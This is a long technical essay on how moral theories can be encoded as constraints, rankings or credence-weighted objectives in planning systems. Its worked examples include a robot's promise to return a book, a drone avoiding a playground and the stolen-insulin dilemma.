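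These computational demands don't include working out what the impact functions should be. *Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that consequentialist theories do badly when computing power is limited, partly because predicting consequences takes a lot of computation under uncertainty and when other agents are present. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* reviews results for Bayesian networks, a standard way to represent probable causes and effects. Calculating probabilities in these networks is NP-hard in general, even approximately. Restricting a network's structure can make the calculation manageable, but the restricted network may misrepresent the real causes.

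### Moral choices in the task model

A constraint can protect people only from harms that the task model represents, and developers usually choose the model's states and actions before anyone writes a constraint. The term "amoral" therefore describes the model's rewards better than it describes the choice of states and actions.

*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) gives the example of a power plant's planner that sets prices and sometimes has to cut off neighbourhoods. If its only prices are high and low, customers will pay the high price when a normal one would have been enough. If the model combines several neighbourhoods into one, the planner may cut them all off when cutting off one would have saved enough power. A rule to cut off as few people as possible can't prevent this, because the planner has no action that cuts off only one neighbourhood.

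A planner can also cause harm when its model is accurate. Suppose shortages are more likely in one neighbourhood because the city has neglected the power lines there for years, and most of the residents belong to one racial group. The planner may cut that neighbourhood off more often, even though race appears nowhere in the model and every probability is correct. Adding race to the model wouldn't solve the problem unless it affected the rewards, the transitions or a constraint.

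Developers can't include every feature, because each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett call the choice of features something of a "dark art" that researchers rarely explain in print. They found no general method for predicting how a change to the states or rewards will affect the people involved, and they argue that many faults appear only when a system is operating in the real world. None of the ethical planning systems they reviewed was in use, as far as they knew.

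They still prefer constraints to adjusted rewards, partly because writing a constraint makes normative assumptions explicit. This is true of the assumptions in the constraint itself, but those in the task model can stay hidden even when a developer explicitly lists the moral community.

At the merge, for example, the model counts vehicles. If Ben is driving a bus with 39 passengers and the planner counts people instead, the total is −205 if the car continues and −241 if it allows. The formula and the road are the same, but the developer's decision about what counts as a member has changed the utilitarian verdict to continue.

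Choosing the members' value functions involves similar decisions. In the experiment, drivers' values depend only on how soon they merge, so an ambulance would count the same as any other vehicle. Nashed and colleagues suggest normalizing value functions that have different scales. But if a commuter's values run from −10 to 0 and a patient's from −1,000 to 0, putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 makes the commuter's worst delay count as much as the patient's death. Few utilitarians would accept that result, though they disagree about how to compare people's welfare.

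Nashed and colleagues conclude that choosing the moral community requires both expertise from outside AI and meetings with the people a system will affect. They doubt that large online surveys of moral opinion, such as the Moral Machine, are specific enough to replace these. Their point also affects how the 2020 design divides work between engineer and ethicist. If the engineer's task model has no cyclists, the ethicist can't write a constraint to protect them, so the ethicist also needs a say in the states and actions. For each harm they want to prevent, the two could check that the model contains outcomes that differ only in whether that harm occurs.

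## Duties that depend on the past or on a whole course of action

A model can include every outcome that matters and still leave out how the machine reached its current state. For example, a household robot might owe a neighbour a book on only one of two evenings that look identical to it. A policy chooses actions from the current state alone, so unless the state records the debt, the robot has to behave the same way on both.

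Ross's theory loses the most from this. *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* groups his duties by their origin, with fidelity and reparation stemming from a person's own earlier acts and gratitude from the earlier acts of others. Act utilitarianism loses less, because under it a promise matters only through its effects, such as the neighbour's disappointment.

### A promise to return a book

Suppose a robot collects a book from a neighbour, Ruth. Half the time the book is a gift. Otherwise it is a loan, and the robot promises to return it that evening. Returning it takes three minutes. The developer's first model has five states: at the door with a gift, at the door with a loan, evening, night and done. At the door the robot can tell whether the book is a gift or a loan, but both door states lead to the same evening state.

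With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot can keep every promise in this model only by visiting Ruth every evening, even when the book was a gift. The value of this policy is 0.9 × −3 = −2.7. If the robot visits with probability *v*, it breaks a promise on a fraction 0.5(1 − *v*) of days. Adding the book's location to the state wouldn't help, since a borrowed book on the shelf looks the same as a gift.

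The repair is to add one bit, which is 1 while a promise is outstanding and 0 otherwise. Every transition in the new model is certain:

| State | Bit | Action | Next state | Next bit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, gift | 0 | go home | Evening | 0 | 0 |
| Door, loan | 0 | promise and go home | Evening | 1 | 0 |
| Evening | 0 | visit Ruth | Night | 0 | −3 |
| Evening | 0 | stay in | Night | 0 | 0 |
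| Evening | 1 | visit Ruth | Night | 0 | −3 |
| Evening | 1 | stay in | Night | 1 | 0 |
| Night | 0 or 1 | rest | Done | 0 | 0 |
| Done | 0 | rest | Done | 0 | 0 |

The broken promise is now the state in which it is night and the bit is 1. If the developer forbids this state, the robot must visit Ruth when it has promised to, and it stays in when the book was a gift. The value is −1.35, so the bit makes the duty enforceable and halves the time the robot takes to honour the duty. The developer could instead penalise that state. The "Night" row resets the bit so that the penalty counts only once.

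Suppose Ruth is out one evening in ten and doesn't want the book left on her doorstep. No policy satisfies the total ban any more unless the developer lets the robot decline loans, and then it has to decline every one, however much its owner wants the book. With a penalty of 10 and a tolerance of 1, a robot that cannot decline loans does have a permitted policy. But visiting Ruth every evening it owes her a book would use less than half of the tolerance, and the robot uses the rest by staying in on about 14% of those evenings.

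Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, also used the example of returning a book. He held that someone who carefully packs and posts the book has not done their duty if it never arrives, though they may deserve praise for trying. A constraint on whether Ruth gets her book is therefore closer to his view than one on whether the robot tries to return it.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) gives the general form of this repair. The designer supplies a finite set of memory states, a starting memory, and a function that computes the new memory from the old memory, the action and the state. A finite memory can't hold everything. An unlimited count of favours, for example, would need infinitely many memory states, so the designer would have to cap it.

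Even a finite memory can greatly increase the number of states. The promise bit turns five states into ten, although the robot can reach only seven of them. In general, *n* independent yes-or-no facts multiply the number of states by 2 to the power *n*. A robot with 1,000 states and ten possible promises needs 1,024,000 states, and with twenty promises it needs over a billion. If each of the ten promises can also have between 1 and 24 hours left to run, each needs 25 values instead of two, and the multiplier rises from 1,024 to about 95 trillion. A robot that accepts only one promise at a time needs just 11 memory values for the same ten promises, not counting deadlines.

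### Favours and amends

Gratitude also needs a bit in the state, but someone else's act sets it. A robot can reliably log its own promises, whereas it has to notice a favour and recognize it as one. Gratitude also has no due date, so the developer could penalize the state in which the robot refuses Ruth's request for help while it still owes her a favour, instead of setting an artificial deadline.

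To encode a duty of reparation, the developer can add an "amends owed" bit, which becomes 1 if the promise is still unkept at nightfall and returns to 0 once the robot has brought the book back and apologized. Breaking the promise also needs its own penalty. If the robot can make amends with a one-minute message and is penalized only for failing to do so, it will break every promise and apologize, because apologizing is two minutes quicker than visiting Ruth.

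### From a formula to an automaton

Choosing the right bits by hand is error-prone, and temporal logic offers a compact alternative. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which Kasenberg and Scheutz used for their norms, the book requirement is

G(promise → (¬night U returned))

G means "always" and U means "until". The formula requires that whenever the robot makes a promise, night does not fall until the robot has returned the book.

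A program can translate such a formula into an automaton, a device with a finite number of modes that changes mode according to what happens at each step. The automaton for this formula needs three modes: clear, owing and broken. A promise moves it from clear to owing, and returning the book moves it back. If night falls while it is in the owing mode, it moves to broken and stays there.

The program then combines the automaton with the MDP. Each new state pairs a state of the MDP with a mode of the automaton, such as "evening, owing". The probabilities come from the original model, and the automaton's rules determine the next mode. The developer forbids every pair that contains "broken", and the solver proceeds as before. The modes "clear" and "owing" do the same job as the two values of the promise bit, so the logic adds no power beyond that of memory, but the developer does not have to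 design the memory.

A compact formula can produce a large combined model. Ten independent promises produce 1,024 combinations, and in the worst case the number of modes grows doubly exponentially with the length of an LTL formula.

Temporal formulas also help with the other theories. An automaton that counts the days of the week could enforce keeping the sabbath, which Rautenbach and Keet left out of their list of divine commands. In virtue ethics, adding the mode to each recorded state can stop a planner from combining steps that exemplars took in different circumstances.

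### Values in a fixed order

In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023) treat temporal formulas as moral values and rank them in levels of importance. Their planner compares two plans on the most important level first and moves to the next only if the plans tie. At each level, it can count how many values each plan satisfies, or check whether one plan satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. The second method leaves some pairs of plans incomparable.

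In one example, a childcare robot shares toys between Adam and Beth. The top level requires each child to end up with at least one toy. The second forbids anyone from taking a toy that someone else has, and the third requires the children to end up with equal numbers. With two toys, the robot satisfies all three levels by giving one to each child. With only one toy, the robot can give it to Beth, which leaves Adam without one. If the developer swaps the first and third levels, the robot keeps the toy, because the children are then equal with none.

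The example combines requirements on the final result with a prohibition that applies at every step. The ranking ensures that no amount of politeness can outweigh safety, which is why Grandi and colleagues preferred it to numerical weights. Ross, however, thought that circumstances determine which duty is stronger. A developer can approximate his view only with narrower formulas, such as one that requires the robot to keep a promise unless someone is in danger.

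*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022), an earlier single-agent version, also ranks the task among the values. In its example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds people in its way. It can ask them to move, which delays it, or sound a loud horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near an operating theatre. The model uses facts such as "delayed" and "annoyed" to record what the robot has done, much like the promise bit. Normally the task ranks last, so the robot asks. Unlike an ECAS, the model lets the developer rank the task above not annoying people when a delivery is urgent. The robot then sounds the horn, though never near the theatre.

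The 2022 paper acknowledges that this approach is less suited to values that plans can satisfy to different degrees. Under the formula for Ruth's book, returning it ten minutes after nightfall fails as completely as never returning it.

The 2023 version also considers what an agent should do when others might act. If several agents could empty a bin and each judges its plans by their best possible outcome, doing nothing looks as good as emptying the bin, because someone else might empty it. Grandi and colleagues break the tie with passive blame, which an agent incurs if it could have upheld a value that failed, given what the others did. By the same reasoning, the robot shouldn't leave Ruth's book in the hall and hope that its owner returns it.

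Their model assumes that the effects of actions are certain, that agents have perfect information and that everyone shares the same values. Li et al. (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, allow for uncertain effects. They translate ranked temporal goals into a weighted automaton and find the policy with the lowest expected dissatisfaction score. But because the scores are finite, a small chance of a serious failure can again count for less than a large chance of a minor one.

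### Obligations with probabilities

Another approach constrains the policy with a logic that includes probabilities. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express, for example, the requirement that a drone avoid a playground with probability at least 0.75. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) place such statements inside a "stit" ("sees to it that") logic. An agent sees to it that a statement is true if its action guarantees that the statement is true, and it ought to do so if every optimal action guarantees this. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extend this definition from single actions to whole policies.

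This definition is odd as an account of moral constraints, because under it the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground if the best policy for its task flies over it. In practice, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check whether the optimal policy meets a requirement and, if it doesn't, use a second program to change the policy until it does. The checking works on fairly large models. With 50,000 states, each obligation they report took between 20 and 25 seconds to check.

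They tested the second program on a drone carrying hazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The best policy for the task has an expected utility of 142 but almost always crosses the playground. They tried three ways of changing it:

- Searching along a line between this policy and the one that best avoids the playground found nothing better than the avoiding policy itself.
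- Following the average of two gradients, one for utility and one for avoidance, brought the probability of avoidance close to 1 and the utility to just under 110.
- Improving avoidance when it was below 0.75 and utility when it was above gave a utility of almost 120.

Under the last method, the probability oscillates around 0.75, although the drone could have achieved 0.998. The planner uses up whatever the limit allows, as it does with a cap on penalties.

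In another test, the drone may fly over the playground if it visits a checkpoint, where staff inspect its cargo. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that the policy that visits the checkpoint has a utility below 40 because the drone can't change its policy afterwards to take the shorter route. A memory bit that records whether the cargo has been inspected would fix this. Their formula also doesn't require the inspection to come first, so a drone could satisfy it by crossing the playground and then visiting the checkpoint. An "until" formula would rule this out.

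Another test case is what a drone ought to do after failing in a duty. If it ought to head for the checkpoint but slips north, it then ought to return to the start and try again. This resembles reparation, but the new obligation depends only on where the drone is. A drone placed there without having failed at anything would have the same obligation. Reparation requires a record of the wrong and of the person wronged.

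### Improving a policy one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set out to find the best policy for the task among those that satisfy a PCTL formula. Their algorithm handles requirements of the form "with probability at least λ, one condition holds until another is met". It works as follows:

1. Find a starting policy that satisfies the formula.
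2. Calculate the task value of each state under the current policy, and the probability of satisfying the formula from there.
3. In one state, calculate this probability for each action, assuming that the agent follows the current policy afterwards. Keep the actions that reach λ, or all of them if the formula can't be satisfied from that state.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest task value if it improves on the current one.
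5. Repeat for the other states until a full pass changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas prove that this leads to a local optimum, a policy that no permitted change in a single state would improve. A much better policy may still exist if reaching it requires two changes at once, such as turning left at two corners to take a shortcut.

Makarova and Abbas found the true optimum in their experiments by checking every policy, which is possible only in very small models. With four states, the algorithm also found the optimum. With six states and a requirement to reach a target with probability at least 0.3, it stopped at a value of 26.03, while the best policy had a value of 78.71. They then let the algorithm sometimes choose a permitted action at random. For a harder requirement, to avoid a hazard until reaching a goal, even the best setting found the true optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. Random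 choices would find it given unlimited time, but Makarova and Abbas regard this as little better than brute force.

The proof also has a gap. The formula has to hold from the starting state, but the algorithm compares each action's probability with λ in the state where the agent takes it. Suppose the robot must return Ruth's book with probability at least 0.5, and floods close the only bridge to her house half the time. When the bridge is open, the robot can carry the book over, which always works, or give it to a passer-by, which is quicker but works only half the time. The algorithm permits giving the book to the passer-by because 0.5 meets the threshold in that state, but the probability of returning the book from the starting state is then only 0.25. Recalculating the probability from the starting state before accepting each change would close this gap.

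Makarova and Abbas consider only policies that don't randomize. This avoids the coin tosses that Ross would have had trouble accepting, but it can lower the task value.

The stit logic contributes little to this method, because the algorithm uses only the PCTL formula. In the logic, a duty is whatever the best policy guarantees, so treating the formula as a duty assumes a second reward function under which complying is best. Makarova and Abbas don't have such a function, and they point out that deciding which courses of action should score highest under it might itself require a logical formula, which would make the account circular.

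### Forgiveness, new commands and unwritten duties

Ruth might tell the robot to keep the book. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) defines a norm as activated when its condition holds, and defeated when a permission creates an exception to it. Ruth's permission would defeat the norm of returning the book, so the robot would violate nothing by keeping it. In the planner, her words would set the promise bit to 0.

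Forgiveness is harder to encode because it comes after the wrong. A developer could let it clear the "amends owed" bit, but the planner would then factor in Ruth's likely forgiveness before deciding whether to break a promise. If she forgives four broken promises in five and only unforgiven ones carry the penalty of 10, breaking a promise has an expected penalty of 2. The developer can prevent this by applying the penalty to every broken promise, forgiven or not. Even then, clearing the bit records only that the robot no longer owes amends, which is a small part of what forgiveness means between people.

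Divine commands can change or arrive one at a time. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention a 2014 method by Lacerda, Parker and Hawes that replans when someone adds a new LTL task. A developer could add a new command in the same way, but its automaton would start with no record of earlier events. If the command were to compensate everyone the robot had inconvenienced that month, the robot could obey only if it had kept a log of those people before the command arrived.

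Some duties do not come from an explicit statement that could be translated into a constraint. Ross's duty of fidelity, for example, covers implicit promises as well as explicit ones. A robot that has returned Ruth's books every Friday for a year may have given her reason to rely on it, even though it never said anything that would set the promise bit.

Learning might supply some of these missing duties. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) has agents learn both prohibitions, which apply at all times, and obligations to pursue goals over time. The agents express these norms in a logical language that describes the objects in a state, which limits the norms they can learn. A robot whose language has no term for a favour cannot form the rule that favours should be repaid, however often it sees people repay them. Even with the right terms, it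 would learn which norms people follow, and someone would still have to judge whether those norms were good.

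## When theories conflict or no policy complies

The people affected by a machine may disagree about ethics, and a developer may want to satisfy more than one of them. Svegliato and colleagues suggest combining several moral principles into one. A policy satisfies the combined principle only if it satisfies each one. This adds little difficulty for the solver, because their three encodings are linear and the combination is a longer list of linear constraints.

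### Requiring a policy to pass every test

The method works when at least one policy satisfies all the theories. At the junction, a total ban on the crowded street, H, requires *x* = 0, where *x* is the probability of taking the short road. A cap on expected penalties with a tolerance of 1 allows any *x* up to 0.5. Both constraints allow the planner to always take the long road, and the ban rules out every other policy.

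Suppose the developer combines the ban with the record of a moral exemplar who takes the short road, drives on when she meets the crowd, and stays at the goal. The short road is the only recorded action at the junction, so the virtue ethics constraint requires *x* = 1, while the ban still requires *x* = 0. Each constraint has a solution on its own, but no policy satisfies both.

Requiring a policy to satisfy every stakeholder's principles also favours whoever wants to forbid the most. If nine stakeholders find the short road acceptable and one forbids it, the car takes the long road. Someone who thinks the car *ought* to take the short road can affect the result only by forbidding the long one, and then no policy complies.

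### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

In the conflict between the ban and the exemplar, every policy gets the label "immoral". A car that takes the short road every day gets the same label as one that takes it once a year, though someone who has to do wrong either way will usually still care which wrong is worse. The duties encoding calculates an expected penalty that could rank bad policies, but the principle only checks whether that penalty exceeds the tolerance. The theories don't share a measure, so the encodings don't determine whether a 0.2 chance of entering a forbidden street is worse than a departure from the exemplar's behavior that is certain to happen.

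The label also cannot mark an act as supererogatory, meaning better than morality requires. Suppose two policies pass, and under one the car waits a minute so a cyclist can cross a narrow bridge comfortably. An ECAS picks the faster policy. The planner by Stojanovski and colleagues, which minimizes harm and then maximizes good, could pick the slower one.

### Going back to the design

When no policy passes, Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to rethink the task model or the ethical context.

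This is good advice for the junction. The developer might ask the exemplar why she took the short road and learn that she could see the street was empty, and that on other days she took the long road. If the state recorded what a driver can see, her record would permit the short road only when the street was visibly empty, and it would no longer conflict with the ban. If the planner had compromised without reporting the conflict, the developer might not have learned that the state was missing this information.

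But the advice assumes somebody has time to follow it. Suppose roadworks close the long road while the car is waiting at the junction with traffic behind it. Standing still is also a way of behaving, and it may block an ambulance. Engineers will have programmed some fallback for when the solver finds no policy, and that fallback is a moral choice that never went through the moral test. Kolker and colleagues see it as an advantage of their planner that it always returns the best available policy, whereas an ECAS may return none.

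The objection is weak when a machine plans once, before it starts, on a map that won't change, because the developer finds the conflict while nobody is at risk. It is much stronger when the machine replans as it moves, as a vehicle would in the traffic of the lane-merging tests, where several constraints left no compliant policy at low tolerances.

### Ranking theories, with some slack

A planner can guarantee an answer by ranking the theories in order of importance. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) describes a planner that does this for ordinary objectives such as driving time and effort. The planner finds the best value for the most important objective, discards actions that fall short of it by more than a permitted amount, called slack, and then optimizes the next objective using only the remaining actions.

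A developer could use moral theories as the objectives and rank them. With no slack, the car takes the long road if the ban on H comes first and the short road if the exemplar does. This method always gives a policy, but the developer has to decide which theory matters more. Without slack, the lower-ranked theory affects the choice only among policies that are equally good under the higher-ranked one.

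Slack softens this. If the total loss on objective *i* may be at most δᵢ, the planner keeps an action in a state only if

maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δᵢ

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* for that objective, and the maximum is over the actions still available. The factor 1 − γ covers the worst case, in which the machine gives up the permitted amount at every step forever. At the junction, let entering H count as −1 for the ban. The short road then loses 0.2. With γ = 0.9, a slack of 0.2 permits a loss of only 0.02 per step, so the planner rejects the short road even though the whole trip would stay within the limit. The developer would need a slack of 2 to permit it. Wray and colleagues note that one can relax the bound in practice.

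Slack on a ban has the same weakness as a cap on penalties, since the planner will use the slack for any gain on the next objective, however trivial. The order of objectives may also depend on the state, which suits ethics better. In the driving example, the planner prioritizes roads where the car can drive itself if the driver is tired, and travel time otherwise. A moral version could put rescue before promises only when a life is in danger, which is closer to Ross's view than a single fixed order is.

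### Weighting theories by credence

A developer who is unsure which theory is true may not want to rank one above the others. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory a credence (the probability that it is correct) and a function that scores each step of the machine's behaviour. The simplest rule is to maximize the sum of the scores, weighted by credence.

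The scores have no common unit, which is also a problem with penalties in the rewards, and neither theory determines how much worse it is to enter H than to depart from the exemplar. Suppose the developer has a credence of 0.5 in each of the ban and the exemplar, and a departure from the exemplar scores −1. If entering H scores −4, the short road has an expected score of −0.8 from the ban, which beats the long road's −1 from the exemplar. If entering H scores −6, the short road's expected score is −1.2, and the long road wins.

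Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for rules under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its units. They tested two of these rules on versions of the trolley problem with different numbers of people on the track. Rautenbach and Keet also used this runaway-train dilemma.

In Nash voting, the algorithm trains a separate voter for each theory and gives each the same budget of votes, weighted by the credence in its theory. In a single trolley problem, each voter does best by putting its whole budget on its favourite action. The theory with the higher credence therefore wins whether two people are on the track or a hundred. Nash voting also never chose a compromise that no theory ranked first.

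Variance voting eliminates tactical voting. It divides each theory's actual scores by how much they typically vary, so a preference counts as strong only by that theory's usual standards. This rule responded to the number of people at risk and found compromises.

Dividing by the variation gives a plausible result when a car meets several junctions. Suppose two junctions are equally common and the exemplar takes the short road at both. The chance of a crowd is 0.2 at one and 0.02 at the other. With equal credences, the car takes the long road at the riskier junction and the short road at the safer one. But if the car meets only one junction, the division removes the effect of the size of the risk. The car then follows the theory with the higher credence, whether the chance of a crowd is 0.2 or one in a million.

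Adding an option that no theory favours can also change which action variance voting selects. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people and scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, the rule-based theory in their tests. It increases the variation in the utilitarian scores far more than in the deontological ones, which weakens the utilitarian preference between the other actions. By their scores, if ten people are always on the track, diverting the trolley requires a credence in utilitarianism just above 50% without the doomsday action and above about 77% with it.

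Arrow's theorem implies that any voting rule without randomness must have at least one of three defects: it lets irrelevant options affect the result, it sometimes overrides a preference that all the voters share, or it makes one voter a dictator. A developer who chooses such a rule therefore has to decide which defect to accept.

### Relaxing a ban when there is no plan

Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, keep a ban in place until it makes the task impossible. (This is Robert Wray, not the Kyle Wray who worked on slack.) Their simulated robot patrols the edge of a warehouse and should not enter a square where a person is standing. The ban can be a hard constraint, which removes those squares from the search for a route, or a soft one, which adds a penalty for entering them.

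In the harder layout, avoiding everyone takes 30 moves. If the robot is limited to 29, the hard constraint leaves no route, so it disturbs no one only because it never moves. The revised version lets the robot disturb one person when no other plan exists, then two, and so on until it finds a route. This robot completed the patrol after 3,913 decisions. A robot with a large penalty for disturbing people also completed it, but needed 14,654 decisions because it had to consider many more routes.

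This repair assumes, as Jones and Wray state openly, that finishing the patrol matters more than not disturbing people. That is reasonable for a courtesy, but if the norm prohibited injuring people, the robot should stay where it is. The repair also doesn't settle a conflict between two moral theories, because someone must first choose which one to relax. At the junction, relaxing the ban sends the car down the short road, and relaxing the exemplar's constraint sends it down the long one.

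They also add a repair in the opposite direction. If the penalty for disturbing people is too low to affect the route much, the robot plans again with a higher penalty and uses the new route if it can still finish in time. A constraint with a fixed tolerance has no equivalent repair.

### Judging a policy by looking back

Kolker and colleagues try to compare policies under several theories without converting them to one scale. Their model, the multi-moral MDP, has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, a starting state, and a fixed number of time steps. It replaces the reward function with a set of moral considerations, a set of moral theories that use them, and a ranking of the theories that allows ties.

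A moral consideration records one kind of morally relevant information. The developer specifies what form the information takes, which can differ between theories, as well as how to get it from a single step, how to combine it over uncertain outcomes, and which values are better. The search also needs a test for whether two values are close enough to count as equal, to determine when to stop. For utilitarianism, the information is a number, and the planner combines these by taking their expected sum. For an absolute ban on stealing, it is "violated" or "not violated", and a policy counts as violating the ban if there is any chance of theft.

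The planner compares policies using hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It judges a decision by looking back from each outcome the decision might lead to, given what was known when it was made. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 0.5 chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it can later regret passing up the chance to save lives, but if it researches the drug and fails, it has nothing to regret, because the risk was worth taking.

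The planner turns this into arguments. Each possible outcome of a policy supplies an argument that the policy was right. An outcome of another policy attacks that argument, according to a given theory, if two things hold:

- the other outcome is better by that theory
- the other policy was also better by that theory in expectation, so the regret was foreseeable

An attack doesn't count if a higher-ranked theory prefers the policy under attack. The planner then adds up the probabilities of each policy's attacked outcomes to get its non-acceptability, and chooses the policy with the lowest total.

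The planner first has to find the candidate policies. It searches outwards from the first state through pairs of a state and a time. For each pair, it keeps a list of vectors that show what different policies could achieve from there. Each vector has one entry per moral consideration. The planner works backwards to update the lists, and drops a vector if another is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. It uses a rough estimate of each state's moral value to direct the search, so it needn't cover the whole model. When the lists stop changing, it extracts the remaining policies and compares their arguments.

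### The stolen insulin

The test case is an old dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some but has not given him permission to take it.

In a two-hour version, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits, so waiting kills him with probability 0.84. If he steals, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Counting each death as −10, the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing. Under utilitarianism, every outcome in which Hal waits and dies is attacked by the outcome in which both live, so waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84. Under an absolute ban on theft, every outcome of stealing is open to attack, so stealing has a non-acceptability of 1. If the two theories rank equally, Hal should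 wait.

The printed formula gives a different total because it counts every attacker. Waiting has three possible outcomes, all free of theft, so stealing would score 3 instead of 1. Dividing the two hours into minutes would raise the score further without changing anything morally relevant. The published results fit a more sensible rule, which counts an outcome at most once for each theory.

The experiment uses 20 steps of ten minutes each. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin, and a 0.2 chance of being arrested on his way to Carla's house. He can leave one of two sums of money, and the larger has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step without her insulin. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

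| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal rank | steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | steal | 0 |
| Both, plus an absolute ban on theft, equal rank | steal | 0.237 |
| Both, plus a ban on theft without compensation | steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 probably comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. But under their own definition, nothing can attack those outcomes on Hal's behalf, because no other policy gives him a better prospect. The number fits outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and Carla dies. If Hal has to survive two steps and avoid arrest, he gets to steal with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. Carla then has an 85% chance of dying in the remaining 18 steps, and 85% of 0.128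 is 0.109.

The absolute ban adds exactly 0.128, the probability that the theft takes place. The milder ban adds three tenths of that, for the cases in which the money falls short. (The published table ranks Carla's welfare lower in the milder case, but 0.147 fits equal ranks.) The ban prevails in the two-hour version because the theft was certain there and added 1. It loses here because Hal usually dies or is arrested before the theft, while waiting has a non-acceptability of almost 1 because it is almost certain to kill him.

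Kolker and colleagues also add a task, with costs and a budget. The planner discards every policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget, picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability from the rest, and uses cost only to break ties. They want to prevent, for example, an investment program from giving a company's money to charity until the company is bankrupt. An ECAS instead applies the moral test first. When the insulin case included a budget, adding the absolute ban changed nothing and the non-acceptability stayed at 0, probably because every policy within the budget involved some chance of theft.

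The model has only 286 state-time pairs, and the search found eight or fewer candidate policies in under a tenth of a second. But the number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the planner compares all of them. Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

### An absolute ban at the junction

Hypothetical retrospection returns a policy for the conflict between the ban on H and the exemplar, where the combined constraints returned none. When the theories have equal rank, the long road's non-acceptability is 1, because its only outcome is open to attack for departing from what the exemplar did. The short road is open to attack only if it leads into the crowd, so its non-acceptability is 0.2, and the car takes that road.

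The planner would take the road even if it led into the crowd 99 times in 100, since 0.99 is still less than 1. The method counts how often the outcome is objectionable under each theory and ignores how serious the objection is. Most people would think driving through a crowd is worse than departing from somebody's usual route.

The developer can prevent this by ranking the ban first, which blocks the exemplar's attack on the long road. But this works only if some policy is certain to avoid H. Suppose the long road has a one-in-a-million chance of leading there. Both roads then violate the ban, which would leave an ECAS without a policy. The ban also no longer favors either road, so it supports no attacks and blocks none, and the car takes the short road to follow the exemplar. A sensible absolutist would want neither result, and would presumably take the road with the tiny risk. To get that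 choice, the developer has to add the probability of entering H as a separate consideration and rank it above the exemplar, and this consideration then does everything the ban did.

When theories are weighted by credence, it again matters whether a forbidden act gets a finite or an infinite negative score. Ecoffet and Lehman give deontology finite scores, such as −1 for diverting the trolley and −4 for pushing a man in front of it, and count it as a success when enough people on the track outweigh these penalties. If the score were infinitely negative, even a one-in-a-thousand credence in the ban would rule out the act in every case.

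A developer who gives absolutism a credence of 0.3 is unsure whether certain acts are always forbidden, but still has to choose a policy. Finite scores are a reasonable compromise for this developer, and using them doesn't imply that enough benefits can justify a forbidden act. However, the resulting machine can't be described as following an absolute rule.
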